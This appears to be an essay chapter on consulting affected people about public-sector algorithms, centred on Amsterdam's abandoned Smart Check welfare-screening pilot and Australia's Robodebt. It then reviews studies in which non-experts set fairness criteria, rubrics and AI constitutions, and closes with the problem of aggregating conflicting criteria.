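Governments sometimes ask affected people for their views before a trial starts. Amsterdam did so with Smart Check, an algorithm for selecting welfare applications for closer review. In March 2022 an advisory council of welfare recipients and their advocates told the city to stop the project. The city made some changes, tested the algorithm on real applicants a year later, and then dropped it. Whether the consultation worked depends on what the council objected to.

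### What the city wanted

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and can pass it to investigators, who may ask for bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. Payments can be late during the investigation. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint report by three news organisations, cites a city adviser's figures showing that more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong.

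Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening. Amsterdam hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) emphasises the debts. People who receive too much welfare must repay it, so catching a mistake early can spare them trouble later.

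The algorithm calculated a risk score from 15 pieces of information about each applicant, such as their assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. It flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and chose a type that lets staff see how each piece of information affects the score.

Officials also had to decide what would make the model fair. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the technical audit by journalists at Lighthouse Reports, gives results for the model's first version that show how much this choice mattered.

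| | Dutch nationals | Other nationals |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Foreign applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged, although flags against Dutch applicants were more often wrong. The city decided to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, so that every group would carry the same burden. It thought the share of flags that were wrong had more to do with efficiency than with harm to vulnerable people.

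This definition is reasonable, but it doesn't limit how many people are wrongly flagged. A model that wrongly flagged 30 per cent of every group would pass, while one that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of one group and 2 per cent of another would fail. The city also aimed to investigate fewer people, but its definition of fairness covered only how wrongful flags were distributed among groups. The people it consulted wanted to know whether the city had a good enough reason to profile applicants at all.

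### What the Participation Council wanted

The Participation Council had up to 15 members, including welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups, and advised the city on work and income policy. City staff first presented Smart Check to the council in the autumn of 2021. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member who had helped found a group for women on welfare in the 1970s, told reporters that "everyone was against it". The members still opposed it after two more meetings.

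The city's account, published on Openresearch.amsterdam in July 2024, lists three objections from the council's formal advice. Members thought it was discriminatory to treat characteristics such as year of birth as signs of risk. They thought the city was processing too much personal data to find a small number of irregularities. They also objected to the city running algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

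In its second objection, the council wrote that using the algorithm was "disproportionate" because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The pilot later scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408. At a rate of 3 per cent, about 47 of the 1,582 would have been fraudulent. Even if the algorithm had caught all 47, it would have flagged nearly nine applications for each fraudulent one.

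The city could answer that it was also looking for honest mistakes, which are more common than fraud and can leave people in debt, and that caseworkers already read every application. *Researchworthiness*, the entry for Smart Check in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, makes a similar argument, that a better screening tool leads to fewer unnecessary investigations and is therefore more proportionate. The 3 per cent figure doesn't settle the matter, but it does show that the council was applying a different criterion from the city's. The city asked whether the tool would treat groups equally and do better than caseworkers, while the council asked whether the problem was big enough to justify the intrusion.

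### Contesting a metric and contesting a purpose

People contest a metric when they accept a project but think its owner is measuring the wrong thing or has set the wrong threshold. They contest a purpose when they think the project shouldn't go ahead even if it hits its targets. Whether better results would satisfy someone shows which of the two they are contesting. An applicant who wants at most one wrongful flag per error, as in the invented benefits case, would accept a sufficiently accurate tool, but someone who thinks the state shouldn't score poor people for suspicion would object however accurate the tool was.

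The Participation Council objected to both the project's design and its purpose. Its complaint about year of birth concerned the design, and the city could fix that by deleting a variable. Its complaint about proportionality was mostly about the purpose. A much higher rate of fraud in Amsterdam might have changed some members' minds, but adjusting the model would not have changed that rate.

The city responded by removing age and other variables that might introduce bias, cutting the number of variables overall, and taking more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly, but it continued with the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have backed the idea, because there was "too much emotion in that group" about the benefits system. He was probably right that no version would have won them over, but people who reject a project's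 purpose are likely to reject every version of it, whether or not they are emotional.

Only the body that represented the people under scrutiny opposed the project. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved it.

### Repairing the model

When the city's analysts tested the first model in May 2022, they found it was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. They tried to fix this by reweighting the training data so that some past cases counted more than others.

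Suppose there are 100 past cases for each group, and investigators judged 60 of the non-Western applicants and 40 of the Western ones worth investigating. A model trained on these cases may learn to associate anything typical of non-Western applicants with risk. To prevent this, the analysts can count each of the 60 as five-sixths of a case and each of the 40 as one and a quarter, so that both add up to 50. They also weight the remaining cases to add up to 50 in each group, which makes the two groups equally risky in the training data.

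After the reweighting, Western and non-Western applicants were wrongly flagged at almost the same rate, and in the city's internal tests the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But the analysts had corrected only for nationality. Lighthouse Reports found that the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew, as did the gap between nationalities in the share of flags that were wrong. As in the bank loan example, improving one measure of fairness made another worse.

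Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, similarly warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. The city improved the metric, but de Zwart, an expert, also contested the project's purpose. He thought the city had used every recommended tool and still gone ahead with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea".

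Elected politicians had no more influence than the Participation Council at this stage. City council members learned of the project only in March 2023, shortly before the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that the city was informing members rather than asking them to vote.

### What happened in the pilot

The pilot most likely ran from April to August 2023. Those dates appear in the city's account and in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG* (Çapkurt, 2025), a Dutch law article that cites the city's final evaluation of December 2023. The Algorithm Register lists the planned dates, April to July, which were written before the pilot had finished. Lighthouse Reports says the pilot started in June.

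Applicants could opt out of having Smart Check score them, and according to Çapkurt nobody did. This is weak evidence that applicants approved, because someone who needs welfare may worry that refusing a fraud check will look suspicious.

The city and the journalists describe the results very differently.

| | City's account | Journalists' account |
|---|---|---|
| Finding applications worth investigating | Better than the old method | Barely different from caseworkers |
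| People flagged or investigated | Fewer wrongful flags | More flags and mostly more investigations |
| Bias | Inconclusive | Women and Dutch nationals more likely to be wrongly flagged |

Çapkurt agrees with the city on the first row, reporting that Smart Check selected applications more effectively than the manual process did. Çapkurt cites a letter that Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, wrote about the evaluation in January 2024. Çapkurt is vice-chair of Amsterdam's Personal Data Commission, which had approved the project, but the article is critical of risk profiling in general.

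The comparison with caseworkers is unreliable in both accounts. Lighthouse Reports explains that Smart Check replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications. Any claim that the algorithm was better or worse than caseworkers therefore relies on how caseworkers performed at some other time. According to the Pulitzer Center's article, a human reviewed each application alongside the algorithm, whereas Çapkurt describes staff going through the flagged ones with a checklist.

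The city and the journalists may also have counted different things. Caseworkers used to flag about 7 per cent of people, which would be about 110 of the 1,582, while Smart Check flagged 408. But staff checked those 408 before anyone began a full investigation, so far fewer people may have been wrongly investigated than wrongly flagged. The city also aimed to reduce the proportion of flags that were wrong, which can fall even as the number of wrong flags rises. For example, if caseworkers flag 110 people and 60 of the flags are wrong, the proportion is 55 per cent. If an algorithm flags 408 and 204 are wrong, it is 50 per cent, but more than three times as many people are wrongly flagged. This wouldn't fully justify the city's account, which refers to a lower number of false positives, but it might explain why officials and journalists formed such different impressions.

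Lighthouse Reports thinks the model flagged too many applications because of its training data. More than half of the applications in that data were worth investigating, because investigators had already picked them out as suspicious. Ordinary applications contain far fewer problems, so the model was too quick to flag them. The city could have raised the threshold for flagging above 0.56.

The bias is harder to explain. During the pilot, women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, whereas the first model had wrongly flagged men more often. The bias by nationality had also reversed. The pilot was small, so the gap between men and women could be due to chance. If equal numbers of men and women applied and 200 applicants were wrongly flagged, a split of 110 women and 90 men would produce a 22 per cent gap. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 18 per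 cent of the time. The real counts may differ, but the journalists could be right about the gap and the city right that it couldn't tell whether the model discriminated.

The journalists had unusually good access. The city ran their tests on its own records and gave them the totals, because privacy law prevented it from sharing individual files. However, the city couldn't exactly reproduce some of its earlier results, so both sets of figures are open to some doubt.

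### Why the city stopped

Groot Wassink decided to stop the pilot because of bias, and told the city council in late November 2023. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias", and that other parties would have been right to criticise him. The council debated the evaluation early in 2024 and accepted his decision on 17 April, though Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the final shelving to the autumn of 2024.

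The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. If the projected savings had been realistic, Smart Check would have repaid this in under three months. So the alderman gave up what looked like a good investment, based on the projections, because the project had failed on fairness. But the savings depended on the tool performing better than the caseworkers, and the journalists doubt that it did.

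Çapkurt criticizes the alderman for stopping the project because he couldn't rule out bias "with certainty". Nobody can ever do that, Çapkurt argues, so the question is how much bias is acceptable. Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, agrees that preventing discrimination completely is almost impossible. A criterion that no system could meet works much like a ban. The Participation Council had originally asked for a ban, and the city could have debated one openly in 2022.

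### Did the consultation work?

In its published account, the city says citizen participation played a "crucial role". It says the council identified variables that might discriminate, the developers removed them, and the final decision reflected the council's concerns. Some of this is hard to dispute. Without the council, the algorithm might well have gone into the pilot with year of birth still in it. The council also predicted the problem that ended the project. Van der Vliet said the possibility of a discriminatory system was "precisely one of the reasons" the group hadn't wanted a pilot.

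But the council's advice may not have caused the decision. The city was already worried about bias before the council gave its advice. Officials began designing Smart Check in 2019, the year the country learned about an algorithm in the national childcare-benefits system. In that scandal, the government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, and it resigned as a result in 2021. The Smart Check team included a bias analysis in its first presentation to the Participation Council. De Zwart also urged the city to stop in early November 2023, a few weeks before it did, and journalists had been asking for documents since January. Any of these could have led to the same decision without the council.

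If the pilot had found no bias, the city would probably have continued the project, since de Koning and others wanted another 12 months of testing even after the bad results. But about 3 per cent of applications would still have been fraudulent, and the council's main objection would have been just as strong. The city never answered that objection. It treated a request to stop as a list of things to fix, and the project then happened to fail for a related reason.

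The consultation changed the model but probably not the project. That is an achievement for 15 advisers, though much less than they asked for. It was consultation, one of the four modes that Delgado and colleagues describe, and the city kept the right to make the final decision.

An official could fairly argue against giving the advisers a veto. The council's members advised on behalf of about 35,000 welfare recipients who hadn't elected them, whereas an alderman answers to an elected city council. Advisers with a veto could also block a project that most recipients would welcome. But this doesn't excuse the city for failing to reply. It could have published its reasons for thinking the profiling proportionate and let the city council vote on the question in 2022, instead of telling its members a year later.

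The Participation Council no longer exists. On 12 December 2023, a couple of weeks after the pilot was stopped, the mayor and aldermen proposed repealing the ordinance that created it, according to Gemeente Amsterdam (2024). The timing doesn't show that the proposal was connected to Smart Check. But advisers have little security when the government can abolish their role by repealing an ordinance.

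### Going back to caseworkers

Applicants still faced a biased process after the city stopped Smart Check. While developing the algorithm, the city had also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few governments do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. After the pilot, those caseworkers went back to screening applications in the usual way. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the project, said it was "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff.

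The pilot was biased in the same direction as the caseworkers, which strengthens this objection. The city may have rejected an algorithm for a fault that its replacement shares. Nobody knows which was worse, because the two were never compared on the same applications. The city had promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times when the journalists published their investigation.

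One reason to be stricter with an algorithm is that a faulty model can affect every applicant at once, while caseworkers make different mistakes and a colleague may catch them. Henk Kroon, who helps welfare recipients with their cases, also fears that officials could "hide themselves behind digital walls". But the city could measure the algorithm's bias and try to correct it, and Chen says the city made no systematic attempt to correct the caseworkers' bias.

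Van der Vliet didn't defend the caseworkers either, and said the council had always called the existing system discriminatory. She and other advocates wanted the city to work on different problems, such as benefits that lag behind the cost of living, the paperwork recipients must file whenever their circumstances change, and officials' distrust of them. IJmker and a colleague wondered whether the money could have paid for staff to contact people in person. De Zwart suggested an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied.

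De Zwart's suggestion shows that people can contest a project's purpose without opposing AI. The alternative could use similar data and methods, but it would succeed by paying more people what they are owed. A consultation that begins with a fraud detector is unlikely to lead to this alternative, because the team has already chosen which mistakes to look for.

### Robodebt

The Australian government judged Robodebt, an automated scheme for recovering supposed welfare overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, largely by the money it was expected to save. The scheme used simple arithmetic instead of AI. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, the government adopted the scheme as a budget measure in 2015 and continued it until November 2019, despite heavy public criticism from late 2016.

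The scheme relied on "income averaging". Officials took a person's yearly income from the tax office and spread it evenly over the year, although the right benefit depended on the person's earnings in each fortnight. A student might earn $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging turns this into $1,000 a fortnight all year, so the student seems to have hidden $1,000 in every fortnight on benefits and gets a demand for repayment.

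This mistake looks like success when success is measured by money recovered, because wrongful debts add to the total just as genuine ones do. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a law blog's digest of the inquiry's report, puts the expected savings at A$1.7 billion over five years for a package of measures, most of it from income matching. InDaily's *Robodebt public servants face prosecution after royal commission report* (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or nearly A$2,000 each on average. A court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and a class action led to a A$1.2 billion settlement the next year. The Royal Commission devoted part of a chapter to the "unreality" of the projected savings, and called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

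Smart Check had a savings forecast too, but its pilot also had to reduce bias and wrongful flags. An official who wanted to stop it could therefore point to a test it had failed. Robodebt's officials had a savings target but no comparable test of whether people owed the money.

Consultation might not have prevented Robodebt. Anyone who had lived on casual work could have told the department that earnings go up and down, but lack of information wasn't the only problem. InDaily reports that the inquiry heard evidence of bureaucrats ignoring serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal. The Prime Minister of Australia's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* says that the government of the time also ignored warnings from victims, staff and community organisations. The statement comes from a rival party, but averaging did continue for three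 years after the public outcry, which supports its claim. Officials might have ignored an advisory panel too.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made consultation a theme of its 57 recommendations. It recommended that the government consult the main advocacy bodies before changing the social security system, and consider a standing group to report on recipients' experiences. It also called for "genuine and receptive" consultation with frontline staff. Economic Justice Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* welcomes these proposals and notes that many of the recommendations had appeared in the organisation's own submissions to the inquiry. None of the consultation proposals would let the people consulted stop a project. Amsterdam had already done much of what they call for when it overrode the Participation Council.

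Two of the inquiry's less noticed recommendations deal directly with the success criterion. Departments that propose a measure to recover money would have to document the assumptions and data behind their forecast and give them to the finance department, which could then test them. The inquiry also recommended that governments publish the rules behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them. These measures might have done more against Robodebt than consultation alone, because checking a sample of averaged debts against payslips would have exposed the error before the first letters went out.

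### A better comparison

Smart Check was a five-month local pilot with human checks, run by officials who had watched a similar scandal bring down the national government. Robodebt was a national scheme that lasted more than four years and sent people real debt notices. Any of these differences could explain why Smart Check did so much less damage, so comparing them can't show that consultation protects people. The two cases do show that a government can consult people without answering an objection to a project's purpose, and that a scheme's mistakes can count as success when it is judged against a savings target.

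Both cases are also well known because something went wrong. Projects that succeed quietly, and bad proposals that advisers reject at the first meeting, rarely attract an inquiry. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment service, notes that there are few independent evaluations of public-sector AI in use. It also mentions SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, which a court in The Hague found unlawful in 2020. If most projects that are stopped are stopped by courts and journalists, consultation may get credit for decisions that officials made because they feared a lawsuit or bad press.

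Cities could test whether consultation changes projects by recording their plans before they consult anyone. Each project team would write down what it intended to build, how it would judge the result and what would make it stop. Researchers would later compare these plans with what the team did. They would also sort the objections into those about metrics and those about purposes, and count how often each kind changed anything. To measure the effect of timing, cities could randomly choose half of the projects for consultation before anyone had picked a technology, and consult on the rest once there was a working model, as Amsterdam did. If objections about purposes have any effect, they should have more effect in the projects with early consultation.

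Researchers would then have to follow the applicants, including those in cities that stopped their projects and went back to caseworkers. Where possible, caseworkers and the algorithm should screen the same applications independently, and investigators should also check a random sample of the applications that neither flagged. If applicants in the cities that stopped fared no better a year later, Berkers would have been right to call stopping no decision at all. If they faced fewer wrongful investigations and no more debts, the Participation Council's advice in March 2022 would have been good, regardless of what the bias tests found.

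## Whether people without technical training can define usable criteria

Affected people may notice harms that a funder's metric omits, but an engineer can't run a complaint as a test. Someone has to turn the complaint into a criterion that others can use to judge whether a system passes. In Amsterdam, officials turned an objection to the whole project into a shorter list of variables. If only technical staff can do this work, giving affected people a right to help set the criteria will mostly benefit the staff who translate for them.

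### From a complaint to a formula

Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, asked 18 people without AI training to judge whether a credit-rating model was fair. The model sorted people in a standard German dataset into good and bad credit risks, and was right about 76 per cent of the time. Participants first said in their own words what fairness meant to them. The researchers then explained eight standard fairness metrics, and participants used a program to choose whom to protect, adapt or invent metrics, and set thresholds. Each session took about 95 minutes and ended with a test of the model against the participant's criteria.

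The participants produced 47 criteria between them.

| How participants made the criterion | Number |
|---|---|
| Used a standard metric unchanged | 15 |
| Combined standard metrics | 8 |
| Devised a new metric for the model's results | 6 |
| Set rules for what information the model may use, or how much it may count | 18 |

According to Luo and colleagues, experts usually pick one metric and apply it to legally protected characteristics such as gender. Participants in their study typically set two or three criteria and protected more kinds of people. Of the 15 criteria that used a standard metric unchanged, 13 concerned characteristics without special legal protection, such as having an unskilled job. One participant protected people over 65 as well as those under 25, whereas credit research typically protects only the young. Two-thirds of the participants also made rules about how the model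 reaches its decisions, for which experts have no standard metrics.

This comparison relies on published accounts of what experts do. Luo and colleagues didn't give experts the same task, and experts with an hour and a half and no manager to satisfy might have been just as inventive.

Some of the criteria were quite sophisticated. Three participants arrived at the false negative rate, here the share of creditworthy people whom the model rejects. Luo and colleagues count this as the participants' own idea because it wasn't among the eight metrics. But one of the eight used the share of creditworthy people whom the model accepts, which is one minus the false negative rate, so the participants had a strong hint.

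A criterion can be easy to apply and still fail to achieve what its author wanted. Nine participants wanted to keep certain information, such as gender or having a telephone, out of the model's training. Anyone can check whether a bank has followed that rule, but a model trained without gender can still use information that correlates with it. One participant asked why a bank should collect such data at all, except perhaps for statistics. A bank needs statistics on gender to find out whether it rejects more women.

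Another participant required that changing a person's gender never change the model's prediction, and that men and women get good ratings equally often. Suppose a model looks only at savings, and 70 of 100 men and 55 of 100 women have enough for a good rating. The model meets the first requirement but misses the second by 15 percentage points, so it counts as fair with a tolerance of 20 points but not with a tolerance of 10. Most participants set tolerances between 0 and 20 per cent.

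The participants later averaged 89 out of 100 on a quiz about fairness concepts, which suggests that they understood what they had made. But when the program couldn't express an idea, the participant only had to describe or sketch it, and a researcher wrote the code on the spot. The sample was also small, fairly young and recruited through a university. Everyone worked alone, and nobody had to merge the 47 criteria into a test that a bank could adopt.

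### Getting a machine to apply the criteria

A company that tests image generators can't ask a panel to look at every picture. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) therefore tried to write down what communities want in a form that an AI model could apply. They held hour-long online workshops with 27 people: ten blind or partially sighted people in the UK, nine from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. Participants discussed real and AI-generated pictures of six objects that matter to their communities, and listed what a good picture must get right.

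The researchers turned these discussions into rubrics, lists of yes-or-no criteria. The rubric for a guide cane, which blind people use to detect obstacles, requires a long straight stick with white sections and a tip at the bottom. It rules out wooden walking sticks and candy-cane stripes. A picture passes only if it meets every criterion.

When researchers applied the rubrics by hand, their results matched the workshop participants' majority view for over 80 per cent of the pictures. That is encouraging, but the participants had discussed these same pictures when they helped to create the rubrics. The researchers then generated 50 new pictures of each object, labelled them by hand, and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, apply the same rubrics. The last column of the table shows how a judge that rejected every picture would have scored.

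| Object | Pictures the researchers accepted | Agreement with GPT-4o | Agreement if a judge rejected everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi (board game) | 18% | 78% | 82% |
| Mridangam (drum) | 10% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam (racing boat) | 0% | 83% | 100% |

GPT-4o's agreement rates ranged from 78 to 88 per cent, but for five of the six objects, a judge that rejected every picture would have done at least as well. Only the guide cane results give clear evidence that GPT-4o could tell good pictures from bad ones overall. The rates also measure agreement with the researchers, who applied the rubrics on the communities' behalf, rather than with the participants. If the researchers match the participants 80 per cent of the time, GPT-4o matches the researchers 83 per cent of the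 time, and their mistakes are unrelated, then GPT-4o would match the participants only about 70 per cent of the time.

GPT-4o judged colours well but shapes poorly, agreeing with the researchers 98 per cent of the time on whether a cane was white but only 39 per cent of the time on whether the braille dots formed a valid pattern. Newer models would probably do better, though Johnson and colleagues note that many of the criteria GPT-4o struggled with were highly important to the communities.

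The workshops did produce information that GPT-4o couldn't supply by itself. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to write a rubric for a braille notetaker, the rubric required a display for visual feedback, which is no use to a blind person. Many real notetakers have ordinary keyboards, but blind participants preferred pictures of ones with braille keyboards because they wanted the public to see tactile technology. An expert on the devices could describe both kinds accurately without knowing which one the community wanted to show.

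### Researchers as go-betweens

In the rubrics study, the researchers chose the objects, ran the workshops, wrote the criteria and labelled the new pictures. Participants disagreed about a third of the workshop pictures, and the researchers decided to leave out contested criteria, such as whether a guide cane may have red reflective tape. Some of the researchers belonged to the communities, which must have helped, but a company that wants to cover thousands of communities would struggle to find a researcher from each one.

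*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) identifies this reliance on researchers as a limit on the rubrics method. It describes an alternative in which a community's own representative rates pictures directly and a model learns from the ratings. The researchers worked with an organisation for people with impaired vision in Kenya and two organisations for people with dwarfism, one in Kenya and one in the United States. They built a separate metric for each, as follows:

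1. The organisation collects 400 photographs that show how its members want to be seen, and describes what matters in each.
2. The researchers feed some of these descriptions to three image generators of varying quality, aiming for 300 pictures.
3. A leader chosen by the organisation rates each picture from 1 to 5.
4. The researchers train a small AI model on the ratings to predict how the leader would rate a new picture.

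The leader of the Kenyan organisation for people with impaired vision can rate pictures without writing any criteria, which allows for judgements that a checklist would miss. The leader would rate a respectful picture of a blind pupil working alongside sighted classmates highly, even if the generator had drawn the braille device imperfectly. A rubric that required every detail to be right would reject the same picture.

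The researchers tested each scorer on 90 to 120 new pictures. Excluding ties, the scorers in the three communities ranked about 61, 68 and 75 per cent of pairs in the same order as the leader, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The best ready-made metric managed about 58, 60 and 67 per cent. The scorers clearly beat the same AI model without the training, but their lead over the best ready-made metric could be due to chance. In a simulated filter, they kept 69 to 90 per cent of the pictures the leaders liked and 20 to 50 per cent of those they disliked. Nobody has reported using such a filter in a real product.

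Researchers have less to interpret with this method, but they still have to screen out offensive pictures, write test prompts and train the model. The method also requires a lot of work from the community. The Kenyan organisation for people with impaired vision held a workshop with 16 people, made field trips and consulted more than 50 people over three months before its leader rated anything. Covering a thousand communities this way would take a thousand such consultations and 300,000 ratings.

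Relying on one leader has drawbacks too. When one of the leaders rated some pictures again six months later, the two sets of ratings agreed only moderately. A member who thinks the leader is wrong also has little to argue with, because a trained scorer gives a picture 2 out of 5 without a rule that anyone can read. Members could dispute a written rule, such as one that a cane must have a tip. For a public decision such as who gets benefits, that ability seems a lot to give up for convenience.

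### A rule for sharing out food

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year trying to merge many people's views into one working rule. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops to organisations such as food pantries. Staff picked the destinations by hand, and a fifth of the organisations received 70 per cent of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm that would share food more evenly, which might mean longer drives for volunteers.

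The 23 initial participants included staff, volunteers, donors and people from the recipient organisations. Each compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients and chose which one in each pair should get a donation, and a simple model learned the participant's priorities from these choices. Fifteen also wrote their own scoring system, assigning points for factors such as poverty or a short drive. When these fifteen were asked whether the model or their own system represented them better, ten chose the model.

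For each donation, every model then voted by ranking the possible recipients. Under the Borda rule, the first of three recipients would get 2 points, the second 1 and the third none, and the recipient with the most points across all the models came top. Participants also decided how much each group's votes should count, on average giving 46 per cent of the weight to the charity's staff, 24 per cent to recipient organisations, 19 per cent to volunteers and 11 per cent to donors.

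*WeBuildAI* reports a simulation of the rule on 1,760 past donations. The less-favoured half of the organisations received about 20 per cent of the food, compared with about 5 per cent when staff chose, and the median drive fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5. The simulation couldn't show whether volunteers would have taken the trips. The people who eat the food had no vote. Lee and colleagues expected them to know little about how deliveries worked, and the charity had no contact details for them, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them.

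Food Rescue Hero's *harnessing data for fairer food distribution* credits a research partnership with Lee for a later tool that suggests recipients to dispatchers at 412 Food Rescue and similar charities. The tool excludes organisations that are closed or can't take the food, then favours those that are nearby or haven't received food recently. It doesn't use data on food insecurity because some areas have none.

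Those two priorities, distance and time since the last donation, are the ones staff weighted most heavily in the 2019 study. One volunteer in that study cared most about poverty, income and access to food, and trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave those factors. The tool may simply use the data that was available. Food Rescue Hero doesn't mention the votes or the weights, so there is no evidence that the charities now use the rule the participants built.

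### A constitution from the public

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, did something similar for a language model. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a list of principles for how the model should behave. The researchers, from Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, invited 1,002 American adults to propose principles and vote on one another's. They then removed duplicates and unsuitable entries, leaving 275 statements.

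To keep a majority from overruling everybody else, the researchers sorted voters into two groups by how similar their opinions were, then scored each statement by multiplying the shares of the two groups that agreed with it. If the larger group contains two-thirds of the voters, a statement supported by 95 per cent of that group and 50 per cent of the smaller one has the support of 80 per cent of all voters, but scores only 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475. A statement with 75 per cent support in both groups has fewer supporters but scores higher, at 0.5625. The cut-off was 0.723, which a statement could reach with about 85 per cent support in both groups.

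*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the experiment as a step towards more democratic AI, but cautions that it still involves a kind of majority rule. That caution is fair for small minorities, because a view held by 5 per cent of people won't form a group of its own and so can hardly affect either share.

About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on making answers accessible to disabled people. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine categories of a standard test and did about as well at mathematics and general knowledge, and human raters found it about equally helpful. People without technical training can evidently write principles that can be used to train a working model.

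It is less clear that the model follows those principles. Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure this, and *C3AI* (2025) observed that researchers had not yet studied how closely such a model follows any particular principle. The participants also only approved or rejected each principle. They did not have to say which should take priority when two conflict, and the researchers left that to the model.

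### When no criterion wins

A benefits department choosing a tool can't avoid conflicts between criteria so easily. Suppose three equally large groups of applicants rank accuracy, speed and the right of appeal.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Accuracy | Speed | Appeal |
| Group 2 | Speed | Appeal | Accuracy |
| Group 3 | Appeal | Accuracy | Speed |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer accuracy to speed, groups 1 and 2 prefer speed to appeal, and groups 2 and 3 prefer appeal to accuracy. Each criterion loses to another by two to one, so none wins, even though every group has a sensible ranking. The Borda rule also produces a tie, with 3 points for each criterion.

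Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the result, because the criterion left out of the first vote always wins. If the department first puts accuracy against speed, accuracy wins and then loses to appeal. If it starts with speed against appeal, speed wins and then loses to accuracy.

If three groups ranked three criteria at random, a cycle like this would occur only about once in 18 times. Real groups often agree more than random rankings would, and most of the statements in Huang and colleagues' experiment drew clear majorities. Cycles are therefore probably uncommon. But groups can disagree about priorities without forming a cycle, and the department still has to choose a tool.

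### What each way out costs

Suppose the department can buy one of three tools and has scored each from 0 to 100 on every criterion. Each group gives 60 per cent of the weight to the criterion it ranks first, 30 per cent to its second and 10 per cent to its third.

| | Accuracy | Speed | Appeal | Group 1's score | Group 2's score | Group 3's score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool X | 90 | 70 | 20 | 77 | 57 | 46 | 60 |
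| Tool Y | 70 | 90 | 40 | 73 | 73 | 54 | 67 |
| Tool Z | 70 | 60 | 80 | 68 | 67 | 75 | 70 |

Minimum thresholds make sure nobody's main concern is ignored. If a tool must score at least 60 on every criterion, only Tool Z passes. At 65, no tool passes, so any group that can set the minimum for its favourite criterion can block every tool by setting it too high. Eight of the participants in Luo and colleagues' study used a softer rule, in which a tool must pass a certain number of criteria (two of the eight required all of them). If two out of three are enough, all the tools pass at 60, including Tool X, which gives applicants almost no chance to appeal.

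Weights always produce a ranking, but they let a high score on one criterion make up for a very low score on another. With equal weights, Tool Z wins. If accuracy gets 70 per cent of the weight, speed 20 and appeal 10, Tool X wins with 79 points, against 71 for Tool Y and 69 for Tool Z. The food-rescue participants set the weights for each group's votes themselves, which is better than letting the charity set them, though they gave its staff nearly half the weight.

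The department could also publish each group's scores separately, as the community scorers do. This would show that each group has a different favourite, which the average hides. Separate scores work well for an image generator because a company can use each community's scorer for pictures of that community. A benefits department needs one tool for everybody, so separate scores would inform its decision, but it would still have to choose between the groups' favourites.

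Deliberation might change the rankings. Suppose Group 3 hears from people who waited months for a decision, and comes to value speed above accuracy as long as mistakes can be appealed. Speed then beats both other criteria by two to one. But discussion takes time, as the three-month consultation in Kenya shows. Confident speakers may wear the others down, and the groups may still disagree at the end.

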